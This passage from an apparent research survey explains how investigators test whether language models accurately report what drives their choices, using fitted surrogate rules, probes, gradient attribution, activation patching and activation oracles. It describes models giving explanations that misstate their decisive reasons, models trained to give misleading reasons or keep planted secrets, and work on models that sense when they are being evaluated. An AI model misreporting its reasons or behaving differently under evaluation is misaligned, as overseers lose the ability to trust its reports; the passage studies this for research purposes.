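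The results for individual models are more informative. On policy choices, GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the decisive attribute 85.2 percent of the time, more often than random naming could have. On software choices, GPT-5-nano without reasoning named it only 36.8 percent of the time, which is worse than random naming, although the surrogate predicted 86.5 percent of its choices. GPT-5-nano may have given the same reason regardless of what had decided the choice.

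In the drug problems, the models named packaging symmetry or label border thickness, both irrelevant attributes, in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases. This result is inconclusive, because common sense would also lead a model to leave them out.

Asking for a single decisive attribute also exaggerates small differences. If rent contributes 0.81 to a choice and travel time 0.80, naming travel time is hardly a mistake. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, using the decisive attribute for the option the model had actually chosen. The model and the surrogate disagreed about that attribute in 42.0 percent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0 percent in the quarter with the largest. Part of this improvement may come from easier questions, because the cases with large gaps probably include many in which the chosen option had only one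 advantage.

They also asked the model, in a fresh context, to score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive the difference was, instead of making a choice. Its highest-scoring attribute matched the surrogate's 61.3 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute it had named alongside its choice.

These scores were more consistent. Two sets of scores for the same problem pointed to the same attribute 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for the direct answers. But when the most common answer to each problem was used, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 56.4 and 57.2 percent. Repeating an interview can therefore reveal unstable answers but can't show that the stable ones are right.

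### Is the report wrong, or the fitted rule?

A mismatch could also mean that the surrogate has identified the wrong attribute. Freedman and Toni tested this by changing the options and checking whether the model's choice changed. They ran the test in three settings, all without reasoning: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software.

In 314 cases, the model named a different attribute from the one that was decisive in the surrogate. The researchers changed each of the two attributes in turn, either deleting it from the descriptions or setting it to medium for both options.

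| Change to the descriptions | Choice changed, surrogate's attribute | Choice changed, model's named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the two disagreed, the attribute the surrogate identified usually had more influence on the choice. Setting an attribute to medium for both options is a better test than removing it, because its absence may itself affect the model's choice, or the model may assume a level for it.

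Changing the named attributes altered about a third of the choices, so they had some influence. But some of those choices would have changed anyway, because the models often gave different answers to the same problem. An investigator can find out how many by repeating the original prompt as often as the altered one. These random changes should affect both columns about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

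Different surrogates also usually gave the same result for which attribute was decisive. The weighted sum gave the same attribute as the two more flexible surrogates in 95.8 and 92.5 percent of cases, averaged over all settings and domains, including the two with an irrelevant attribute. The models' direct answers matched the three surrogates 61.0, 60.9 and 60.5 percent of the time. These three match rates should have varied more if the choice of surrogate caused most of the mismatches.

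However, none of the three surrogates can represent a cutoff. If a model rejected any drug with low safety, all three could misjudge what decided a choice, and the model's own answer could be right. The 314 cases suggest that this was not the usual explanation, at least in the three settings tested. An investigator who suspects a cutoff can build pairs on both sides of it and test whether the model's account or the surrogate predicts the choices better.

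### Models without a settled preference

This comparison assumes that the model has a preference to report. A model that has to recommend one of two flats will name one even if it has no consistent preference between daylight and quiet. If asked whether daylight or quiet matters more, it will also pick one, perhaps because of the question's wording. A mismatch between the two answers would then show nothing about the model's self-knowledge.

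*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much forced answers matter. It compared two rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, the models said which of two values should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas facing an AI system. A chosen action counted as a win for the values behind it, and a rejected action as a loss. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

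When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlations varied widely, and Llama-3.1-405B's was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer the general questions with "equal" or "it depends", and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7.

Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in both comparisons and only the general questions changed, so much of the apparent gap between its stated and revealed values came from forcing it to rank values when it had no clear priority. But the higher figure is selective. Between 48.2 and 100 percent of the models' answers to the general questions were neutral, so the new rankings are based on at most about half of the comparisons.

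When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, some of which hardly ever chose an action. If a model gives a neutral answer to 95 percent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain for ranking 16 values. The model may have no overall order of priorities, or 150 decisions may be too few to reveal one. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that studies should measure neutral answers instead of discarding them.

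More capable models showed a closer match between the two rankings, but only when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the general questions and not in the dilemmas. The evidence comes from 16 models, and by one of the two statistical measures, the result could have been due to chance.

They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions for the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer and often moved them further apart, including for all the Claude models. The models in the medical experiments also did not reliably apply the costs they were told to use. An accurate description of a model's priorities may therefore be useless as an instruction.

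For the flats, an investigator can offer "equal" and "it depends" as answers in the interview and count how often the model gives them. The investigator should count "equal" as correct if the estimated weights of daylight and quiet are about the same. If the model answers "it depends", the investigator should ask what it depends on. The reply may reveal an exception to add to the decision tree, such as quiet mattering more for a bedroom that faces the street. The model may also have answered "it depends" only because the question didn't state the levels of daylight and quiet.

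In the choice experiment, the investigator should still require a recommendation if real users will always get one. Repeating each pair in both orders shows how firm the model's preference is. If the model recommends each flat about half the time, or always picks whichever is listed first, it has no preference between them to report. The results should include the share of such pairs, because a surrogate assigns weights to every attribute even when the choices are close to random.

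### How people compare

Plunkett and colleagues note that their models, after training on reports, came close to the best accuracy found in people, citing a correlation of 0.80 from Morris and colleagues. The two figures measure different things. The people had just made 100 choices and could remember them, while the models answered in fresh contexts. The figure for people also averages each person's separate correlation, while the figure for the models combines all the characters.

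People had no special training in reporting their weights, so a fairer comparison is with the models' reports of their untrained preferences, before the models were trained on reports. Those correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, well below people's averages for homes and somewhat below their average of 0.57 for films.

The human results were partly due to people using simple rules. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score close to 1. Excluding these people, the averages in the two studies of homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

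Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists, who expected a much lower correlation for homes, 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Results also varied widely between participants, some of whom did worse than chance.

The study's paid observers served as its common-sense control. Their average correlation was lower than that of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. General knowledge and a record of the choices therefore accounted for much, but not all, of the accuracy. An investigator can run the same control on a language model by showing its choices to a second model and asking it to estimate the weights behind them.

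People were worse at reporting how they combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified which of three shortcuts they had used, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting advantages. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time. The experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tested only reported weights, not whether models can report the other parts of a decision structure, such as a cutoff or the order in which they apply their criteria.

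Explanations of single decisions can look more accurate than they are. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between two gambles in each of 20 problems and explain every choice in writing. A language model then checked each explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding the worst outcome. In 95 percent of cases, the reasons it found favored the gamble the person had chosen.

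This does not mean people reported their attribute weights with 95 percent accuracy. Someone who has just chosen the safer gamble is unlikely to defend it with a reason for choosing the riskier one, whatever determined the choice. A language model could reach a similar figure just by giving reasons that fit the flat it had recommended.

Predicting other choices is a harder test for an explanation. Fuławka and colleagues compared the reasons people had written down with a list of every reason compatible with their choices. The written reasons predicted new choices as well as the full list did, or up to 3.5 percentage points better. Their predictions also relied on fewer reasons, the equivalent of about 25 instead of 40. The advantage in prediction is small, but it suggests the explanations contained information that the choices alone did not.

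The reasons also varied much more between problems than between people. The reasons typical of a problem predicted 76.3 percent of new choices, while the reasons typical of a person predicted 65.1 percent, no better than the average reasons across all people and problems. If models are similar, asking one how it generally decides will reveal less than asking how it decides in a narrow domain.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering may be better evidence of how it decides than a later interview, since the reasoning can influence the decision, but the support for this is indirect. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* analysed 44,038 choices with transcripts of what people said while deciding, and the transcripts predicted behaviour better than classic cognitive models did. Plunkett and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which language models' written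 reasoning did not always reflect what had influenced their answers. In Freedman and Toni's 2026 results, models that reasoned first named the decisive attribute more often in nine of twelve comparisons and less often in the other three, all with Ministral, but the researchers did not score the reasoning itself.

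## Testing the recovered rule against the model's internal workings

Researchers can also test a recovered rule inside the network. If the commute influences which flat a model recommends, information about the commute has to pass from the listing through the network to its output, so altering that information on the way should change some recommendations. If it never does, the commute doesn't belong in the rule.

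Such tests need access to the network itself. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes a typical published network, Llama 3.1-8B. The model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Its 32 *layers* update these numbers in turn. The model then scores each of the 128,256 tokens it could write next. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it.

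### The gap between two answer scores

If a prompt allows only the answers A and B, the investigator can subtract B's score from A's. At the standard sampling setting, this difference plays the same role as the sum in the logistic formula for flats. The investigator can therefore calculate the probability of each answer from a single run, whereas someone who sees only the answers would need many repetitions to estimate it.

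The gap includes any position bias, which the investigator can remove by swapping the order of the flats and measuring again. Suppose the gap in favour of whichever flat is listed first is 1.5 in the original order and 0.5 after the swap. Half the difference between the two gaps, 0.5, is the preference for the flat that was originally listed first. Half their sum, 1.0, is the advantage of being listed first.

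Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this correction to estimate how models weigh return against risk. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described only by their expected annual return and its standard deviation. For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the scores for 680 pairs in both orders. For five commercial models, they relied on repeated choices. They fitted this formula:

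gap = κ × (difference in μ − β × difference in R), with R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, κ is how strongly a difference in value affects the scores, and β is the model's risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, moving from a portfolio with a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 30 to one with a 14 percent return and a standard deviation of 40 raises R by 796, from 1,000 to 1,796. The extra four points of return are worth the risk only if β is below 4 / 796, or about 0.005. The formula therefore predicts that the two Qwen models take the riskier portfolio and Ministral takes the safer one.

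The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, but the size of the gap between the two options was less stable. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one of the letters used to label them. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the gap between the original two. So the gaps are better evidence of which option a model prefers than of how strongly it prefers it.

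As a check, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. The estimates on new pairs were close, at 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from their standard errors narrowly exclude them. The method can therefore recover a preference of the assumed form, but this check doesn't establish that ordinary models have one. The formula did, however, account for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models' gaps. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the estimates may not hold for models that reason first.

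A score gap is a good measure for tests of the network's internal workings because it can reveal changes too small to flip a recommendation. But it is still an output, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

### Tracing the commute through the network

A linear probe tests whether the commute can be read from the activations:

1. Write several hundred pairs of listings in which flat A's commute varies independently of everything else.
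2. Run the model on each pair and save the activations at one layer for the last token before the answer.
3. Using some of the pairs, fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the commute. With only two activations, the result might be 6 + 10 × the first + 12 × the second, so values of 0.5 and 2.0 would give 35 minutes.
4. Test the formula on the remaining pairs, preferably with different wording. Llama has 4,096 activations per token and layer, so with fewer pairs than that, a weighted sum could fit the original commutes perfectly by chance.
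5. Repeat this at other layers.

If the probe works, that layer contains information about the commute, but later layers may not use it. The same may be true of the listing's reference number, and if a second probe can read that number too, readability is weak evidence of use. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the commute may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

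Gradient attribution starts from the answer and works backwards. For each number that represents an input token, the investigator calculates how fast the gap between the answer scores would change if that number changed slightly. This rate of change is the *gradient*. The score of token t combines the gradients for all its numbers:

s(t) = ‖∂(score of A − score of B) / ∂e(t)‖

Here e(t) is the list of numbers representing the token, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The investigator can add up the scores of the tokens in "30 minutes to work" to get the commute's attribution and compare it with the rent's.

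Gradients measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in one listing. If a model has a cutoff at 45 minutes, the commute's gradient may be close to zero for a flat 20 minutes away, even though the model would reject a flat beyond the cutoff. The investigator therefore needs to test listings close to any suspected cutoff. These attributions also have no sign, so they can't show whether a longer commute makes the model more or less likely to choose a flat.

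*Activation patching* changes the activations and measures what happens:

1. Write two versions of a pair that differ only in flat A's commute, 30 or 55 minutes, and have the same number of tokens. Suppose the gap in favour of A is 2.0 with the short commute and −1.0 with the long one.
2. Run the short version and save its activations.
3. Run the long version, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations with the saved ones. Let the later layers continue from there.
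4. Measure the gap again. If it is now 1.4, the replacement has restored 2.4 of the original difference of 3.0, or 80 percent.
5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens. As a control, patch between versions that differ only in the reference number.

Patching can also test whether a decision depends on the information a probe has found. The investigator changes the activations just enough for the probe to read 55 minutes instead of 30, and leaves everything else alone. If the gap hardly moves, the decision probably doesn't depend on that information. The network may still use a copy of the commute stored elsewhere, so ruling out the commute takes several such tests. A large change can also create activations that never occur in normal use, and its effect may then reveal little about ordinary recommendations.

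In principle, patching can distinguish rules that make the same choice in every possible case. If the network calculates a total for each flat before comparing them, then somewhere in the network, swapping the activations for a cheap, distant flat with those for an expensive, central flat with the same total should not change the choice. If it compares the rents first, the activations somewhere should depend only on the two rents.

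### A gender direction that hardly matters

Ma looked for decision variables inside Llama 3.1-8B while it played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. The prompt assigned the model a gender and an age, and specified whether it could take money as well as give it and whether it would meet the recipient afterwards. Ma analysed the 571 of 1,000 trials in which the model calculated the outcome correctly. The model gave half of its $20 in 371 of them and nothing in the other 200. It was clearly more likely to give when it could not take money or when it would meet the recipient. Playing a woman multiplied the odds of giving by 1.24, which could easily be due to chance, and age made no difference.

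To find gender in the activations, Ma subtracted the average activations for male characters from those for female ones at each layer. This gives the direction in which the activations shift when the gender changes. The difference between trials in which the model gave $10 and trials in which it gave nothing provides a direction for the decision. The two directions were moderately aligned, with a cosine similarity between 0.25 and 0.75, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But changing the gender barely shifted the activations along the decision direction, while changing whether the model could take money shifted them much more. Judging by alignment alone would therefore have exaggerated the importance of gender.

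Ma then took the part of the gender direction that lies along the decision direction and added it back into the activations, using 61 strengths at each of 31 layers. Gender had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 of the 1,891 combinations. Ma concludes that such injections can substantially alter how gender relates to the decision.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the injections did not change the effect of gender. The strength of the injection was almost unrelated to that effect, with a correlation below 0.05. Female characters were more generous in 315 of the 320 significant results, even though about half of all the injections pushed the other way. If the true effect of gender had stayed at its original estimate, roughly a fifth of the tests would be significant by chance, nearly all in this direction, compared with the 17 percent observed.

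The design may explain why. The part of the gender direction that lies along the decision direction is a multiple of the decision direction, and Ma added it for both male and female characters. That could make the model more generous overall, but there is little reason to expect it to change the difference between male and female characters. A more direct test would patch the male version of the gender information into trials with female characters and measure whether the model gives a different amount.

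### Internal tools on models with known rules

With an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether an internal tool has found the right rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 720 small models to follow rules that the researchers had chosen. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and answers whether to buy it. The description has ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The other scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

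Each rule was a random decision tree with a depth of one to four, which is the number of fields it checked before deciding. A tree of depth one might be "buy the car if it is used". The researchers trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion adjustable numbers, on 100,000 examples each. They kept only the copies that followed their tree in over 95 percent of new cases.

A third of the models learned to add the true reason to their answer. Another third learned to give a misleading reason, taken from a different tree that used none of the same fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

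For each trained model, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's decisions and proposed a rule that the model might be following. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. GPT-5.1 could also receive one other source of information, such as the trained model's own explanation. To get that explanation, the researchers had the trained model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because".

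The internal tools included gradient attribution and relevance patching (RelP), a variant that changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers. The *logit lens* converts the activations at each layer directly into scores for the next token. A similar tool lists the tokens that most resemble the activations. *Sparse autoencoders* split the activations into many features with short descriptions, such as "car brands and models". *Circuit tracing* maps how these features influence one another and the answer.

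The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all depths and scenarios. The 90 percent confidence intervals are about plus or minus two points.

| Added to the ten decisions | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
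| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder with gradients | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave misleading explanations or none, the gradient-based methods improved on the accuracy achieved using decisions alone by about three to five percentage points. The other internal tools did not reliably help.

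Prediction accuracy fell steeply as the rules became more complex. Without trained explanations, accuracy with RelP was 96.6, 90.4, 70.9 and 60.8 percent at depths 1 to 4, compared with 94.4, 83.9, 64.5 and 57.2 percent without a tool. A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits, each with its own cutoff or category, and ten cases are too few to recover them all. RelP gave a larger advantage in identifying which fields mattered, with an F1 score of 56.7 percent at depth 4, against 34.0 percent without a tool.

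A simple program without access to the model's internals did nearly as well as the gradient-based methods. It generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten decisions, and combined the votes of the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three conditions. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. Even so, better analysis of the ten decisions might have provided part of what the gradients added.

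RelP's advantage was about ten points when GPT-5.1 was given only three decisions, and it shrank with more decisions. RelP should therefore improve prediction less for an investigator who can collect hundreds of choices about flats.

### When an internal tool can improve predictions

Zhong and colleagues designed the three conditions to avoid what they call the *elicitation confounder*. An internal tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule when simply asking the model would have revealed it too. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

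0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the record of observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case, and Y the model's decision in that case. Acc is the best accuracy any predictor could achieve with the listed information. I, the *conditional mutual information*, measures how much W adds to what someone who already has D, V and X can know about Y. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

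The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable decision. A tool can improve the predictor's accuracy only by changing the estimated probability of "yes", and the gain can't exceed the average size of that change. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the change by the amount of information in the tool's output.

If a faithful explanation states the whole rule, the explanation and the new case together determine the decision, so I is zero and no internal tool can improve the best possible prediction. The same is true if the observed decisions are enough to work out the rule. A tool may still help an investigator who makes poor use of the decisions. It may also show which of two equivalent rules the network follows, even though this improves no predictions. The bound allows this because it concerns only predictive accuracy.

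### Why most of the tools failed

To explain the failures, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the tools assigned to fields in the car scenario. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was scored, what value it had, and whether it was part of the model's rule. Only the last kind of variation helps recover the rule.

For RelP, a field's identity explained 3.4 percent of the variation, and its presence in the rule explained another 55.5 percent. The corresponding figures were 5.3 and 19.0 percent for ordinary gradients, and 46.8 and 2.3 percent for the logit lens. The researchers conclude that most of the tools picked up the description of the car rather than the calculation behind the decision. For example, a sparse autoencoder feature for BMW cars may be active whenever a BMW appears, even if the brand does not affect the answer.

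Even RelP can give a high score to a factor that plays no part in the decision, so its scores need a baseline. One model bought any used car, whatever its price, yet RelP gave price a score of 6.82 and condition 7.85. Across the models, price averaged 7.3 and condition 2.5 when they were irrelevant, so this model's price score was ordinary but its condition score was unusually high. For the flats, an investigator could get a similar baseline by asking about the same listings but with a question that doesn't involve the commute, such as which description mentions a balcony.

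The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. The best of its 78 versions was only one to two points more accurate than RelP, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a small model with planted rules and labelled fields may not represent larger models, whose rules may depend on features the text expresses only indirectly. They argue that tools that fail in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. But planting a rule may put some tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoders, for example, were built for the original Gemma model and may have no features for a rule added later. Mixing general text into the training to keep the models closer to the original did not help. The comparison also left out trained linear probes and plain activation patching, so it does not show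 how well either would have done.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Newer tools let an investigator ask about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model. An *activation oracle* is usually a copy of the model under study with additional training. Its prompt contains a question and several placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the program adds the activations under study to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders:

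new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of activations and v is the list from the other model. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from different sources have a similar scale. The oracle then answers the question as it would any other.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about another model's instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In others, it predicted the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

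Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle's answers on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a secret word without naming it. The prompts didn't contain the word, so the oracle couldn't succeed by repeating the text. It named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal tool. In another test, it identified hidden instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal tool. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that didn't look inside the model, which was to have the model complete a phrase such as "The secret is".

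An oracle may sound as certain when it is wrong as when it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and confidence measure. The oracles were right between 17 and 65 percent of the time, and their stated confidence provided no useful information. One oracle, for example, claimed 100 percent confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer.

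The best method was to list the 20 possible words and compare the oracle's scores for each. This raised accuracy for every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. Without such a list, the researchers could estimate confidence by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. Torrielli and colleagues cite work by Jakkli and colleagues, who found that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

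Even a choice between listed answers needs a control for order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers mentioned the two options in both orders and averaged the score gaps. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on a particular kind of activation can leave an oracle unable to read specific concepts. The same paper describes *natural language autoencoders*, which pair a model that describes activations with another that turns the description back into activations. The quality of the reconstruction is a partial check on whether the description left anything out.

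Recovering a secret word doesn't show that an oracle can report attribute weights. If asked whether rent or commute mattered more to a recommendation, it could read both figures from the activations and then guess the answer from common sense. To check, an investigator could train several copies of the model to follow unusual rules, such as preferring long commutes, and see whether the oracle can pick each copy's rule from a fixed list. If it can, the investigator can ask it about the original model and use activation patching to test whether the attribute it names affects the recommendation.

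## Comparing the recovered rules of different models

Developers who want to replace the language model on a property website need to know whether the new model will recommend different flats. Comparing the two models' attribute weights is not a reliable way to find out. Models that make the same trade-offs can have quite different weights, and an equal weight on one attribute doesn't mean that both models treat it the same way.

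### The same test for every model

A fair comparison changes only the model. Every model gets the same pairs of flats, in the same wording and in both orders. The investigator fits the same kind of surrogate to each model and tests it on the same held-out pairs. The sampling settings must match too, especially the *temperature*, a number that sets how randomly the model chooses each next word. If one model always reasons before it answers, the investigator can run the other with and without reasoning to see how much difference reasoning makes.

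Each model then answers every pair several times in fresh contexts. Without these repeats, the investigator can't tell whether two models' answers differ because the models decide differently or because each is inconsistent. Suppose model A recommends a particular flat with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.5. Two answers from A agree 82 percent of the time, two from B agree 50 percent of the time, and one from each agree 50 percent of the time. The average agreement within the models is therefore 66 percent, 16 percentage points higher than the agreement between them. This gap always equals the squared difference between the two probabilities, here 0.4² = 0.16.

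The same calculation works for a whole test. Suppose model A repeats its own answer 80 percent of the time, model B repeats its own 76 percent of the time, and the two agree with each other 70 percent of the time. The average self-agreement is 78 percent, so the gap is 78 − 70 = 8 points. The square root of 0.08 is about 0.28, so the models' probabilities of recommending a given flat typically differ by about 28 percentage points. The 30 percent disagreement between the models would overstate this difference, because two runs of the same model disagree 22 percent of the time on average.

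### Why raw weights mislead

Suppose the logistic surrogate for model A has a weight of 1.2 for rent and 0.8 for travel time, and the one for model B has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Model B seems to care half as much about both. But the ratio of the two weights is the same, so both models would accept the same increase in rent for a shorter journey. They differ only in how consistently they act on this trade-off:

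| The flat compared with its rival | Probability of choosing it, model A | Probability of choosing it, model B |
|---|---|---|
| One level cheaper, one level farther away | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| One level cheaper, two levels farther away | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Two levels cheaper, same travel time | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Both models favour the same flat in every row, but model B's probabilities are closer to 0.5. Its choices are more random, which makes all its weights smaller by the same factor. If a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature halves every weight without changing the trade-offs. Even at equal temperatures, one model may have larger gaps between its answer scores than another.

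Ratios of weights remove this scale, but they fail when the denominator is close to zero, as with Gemini and the hotel club. Dividing each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights is safer.

The website's developers can also compare the recommendations that the two surrogates predict, rather than their weights, on a large set of realistic pairs. The share of pairs on which the surrogates pick different flats shows how much would change for users. This share depends on which pairs are in the set, but the surrogates for models A and B would never pick different flats.

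The most demanding comparison tests each model's surrogate on the other models' choices. In this invented example, a third model, C, cares mostly about daylight:

| Rule | Correct for model A | Correct for model B | Correct for model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for model A | 84% | 74% | 63% |
| Surrogate for model B | 83% | 75% | 64% |
| Surrogate for model C | 66% | 62% | 85% |
| "Take the cheaper flat" | 72% | 67% | 58% |

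The useful comparisons are within each column. Model A's surrogate correctly predicts only 74 percent of model B's choices, but model B's own surrogate does hardly better, so model B is harder to predict rather than different in its priorities. Model C's surrogate predicts the other two models' choices less accurately than the rule about rent does. To learn more, an investigator should look at the pairs on which the surrogates disagree. These pairs may also reveal a cutoff that only one of the models has.

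### Economic policy across five models

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with an experiment that varied several predicted effects of an economic policy at once. In the paper's latest version, from December 2025, most of the models strongly favoured high growth, low unemployment and low inequality, and gave less weight to low inflation and low public debt. The preferences for low unemployment and low inequality remained strong even when the decision concerned monetary policy. The models also showed loss aversion, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

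The abstract of the first version, from July 2025, instead lists growth among the concerns to which the models were less sensitive. The levels in that version probably explain this. Growth was forecast to rise by either 2 or 0.5 percentage points, so even the worse level was a gain. Inequality, by contrast, either fell or rose, and inflation was either near 2 percent or at 5 percent. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's average rating of a policy was 63 with high growth and 60 with low growth, compared with 69 with low unemployment and 53 with high unemployment. The low weight on growth therefore measures how little an extra 1.5 points added to an existing gain, not how the model would rate a policy that shrinks the economy. If losses count for more than gains, as the later version reports, an attribute that varies only between two gains will look unimportant.

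The first version also gives each model's weights for one decision, whether a finance minister should adopt a fiscal stimulus package. Each package had seven forecasts, and each forecast could take two levels, which gave 128 combinations. Chupilkin had each of five models rate every combination 100 times. The weights below are the points a package lost for a bad forecast, and the ratios are calculated from them.

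| Model | High unemployment | High inequality | Inequality / unemployment | Inflation / unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 16.3 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku | 12.1 | 9.2 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7 | 9.9 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.6 | 17.4 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The two Claude models took off almost the same number of points for high inequality. But relative to unemployment, inequality counted three times as much for Haiku as for Sonnet. For Sonnet, unemployment outweighed the other six forecasts put together. One package might have low unemployment but high inequality and a high risk of bank stress, and another the reverse. Sonnet's weights favour the first by 25 points, and Haiku's favour the second by about 6.

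All five models responded most to unemployment, but the trade-offs below that in the ranking vary a lot. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models, which is fair only for the top of the ranking.

Ratings add to the scale problem because some models spread their ratings more widely than others. Haiku's ratings had a standard deviation of 12.1 points and GPT-4o's 28.8. GPT-4o-mini's results show why all models need the same wording. When the prompt made it a central bank governor voting on interest rates instead of a finance minister, the weight it gave inflation relative to unemployment rose from 0.34 to 0.74. If two models had been given these different prompts, the effect of the wording would have looked like a difference between the models.

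### Twenty models that had to do what they chose

The economic ratings had no consequences for the model that gave them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) gave 20 models from ten developers a choice between two pieces of work and made them start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 in ten categories. Nine categories used real questions from Quora. The researchers wrote the tenth, "leisure", by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from nine industries. The researchers cut off these answers after 300 tokens to save money, but the models could not have known this when they chose.

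In a further experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in models with greater general capability.

Wang and colleagues used the choices to estimate a score for each question and task. As in the logistic model for the flats, the difference between two options' scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other. They then measured how similarly the models ranked the options. The table shows the median correlation over all pairs of models. The last column converts this correlation into approximately how often two models would put two options in the same order, which would be 50 percent by chance.

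| What the models ranked | Median rank correlation | Same order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 categories of questions | 0.79 | 80% |
| 200 questions | 0.63 | 72% |
| 9 industries | 0.53 | 68% |
| 180 professional tasks | 0.46 | 66% |

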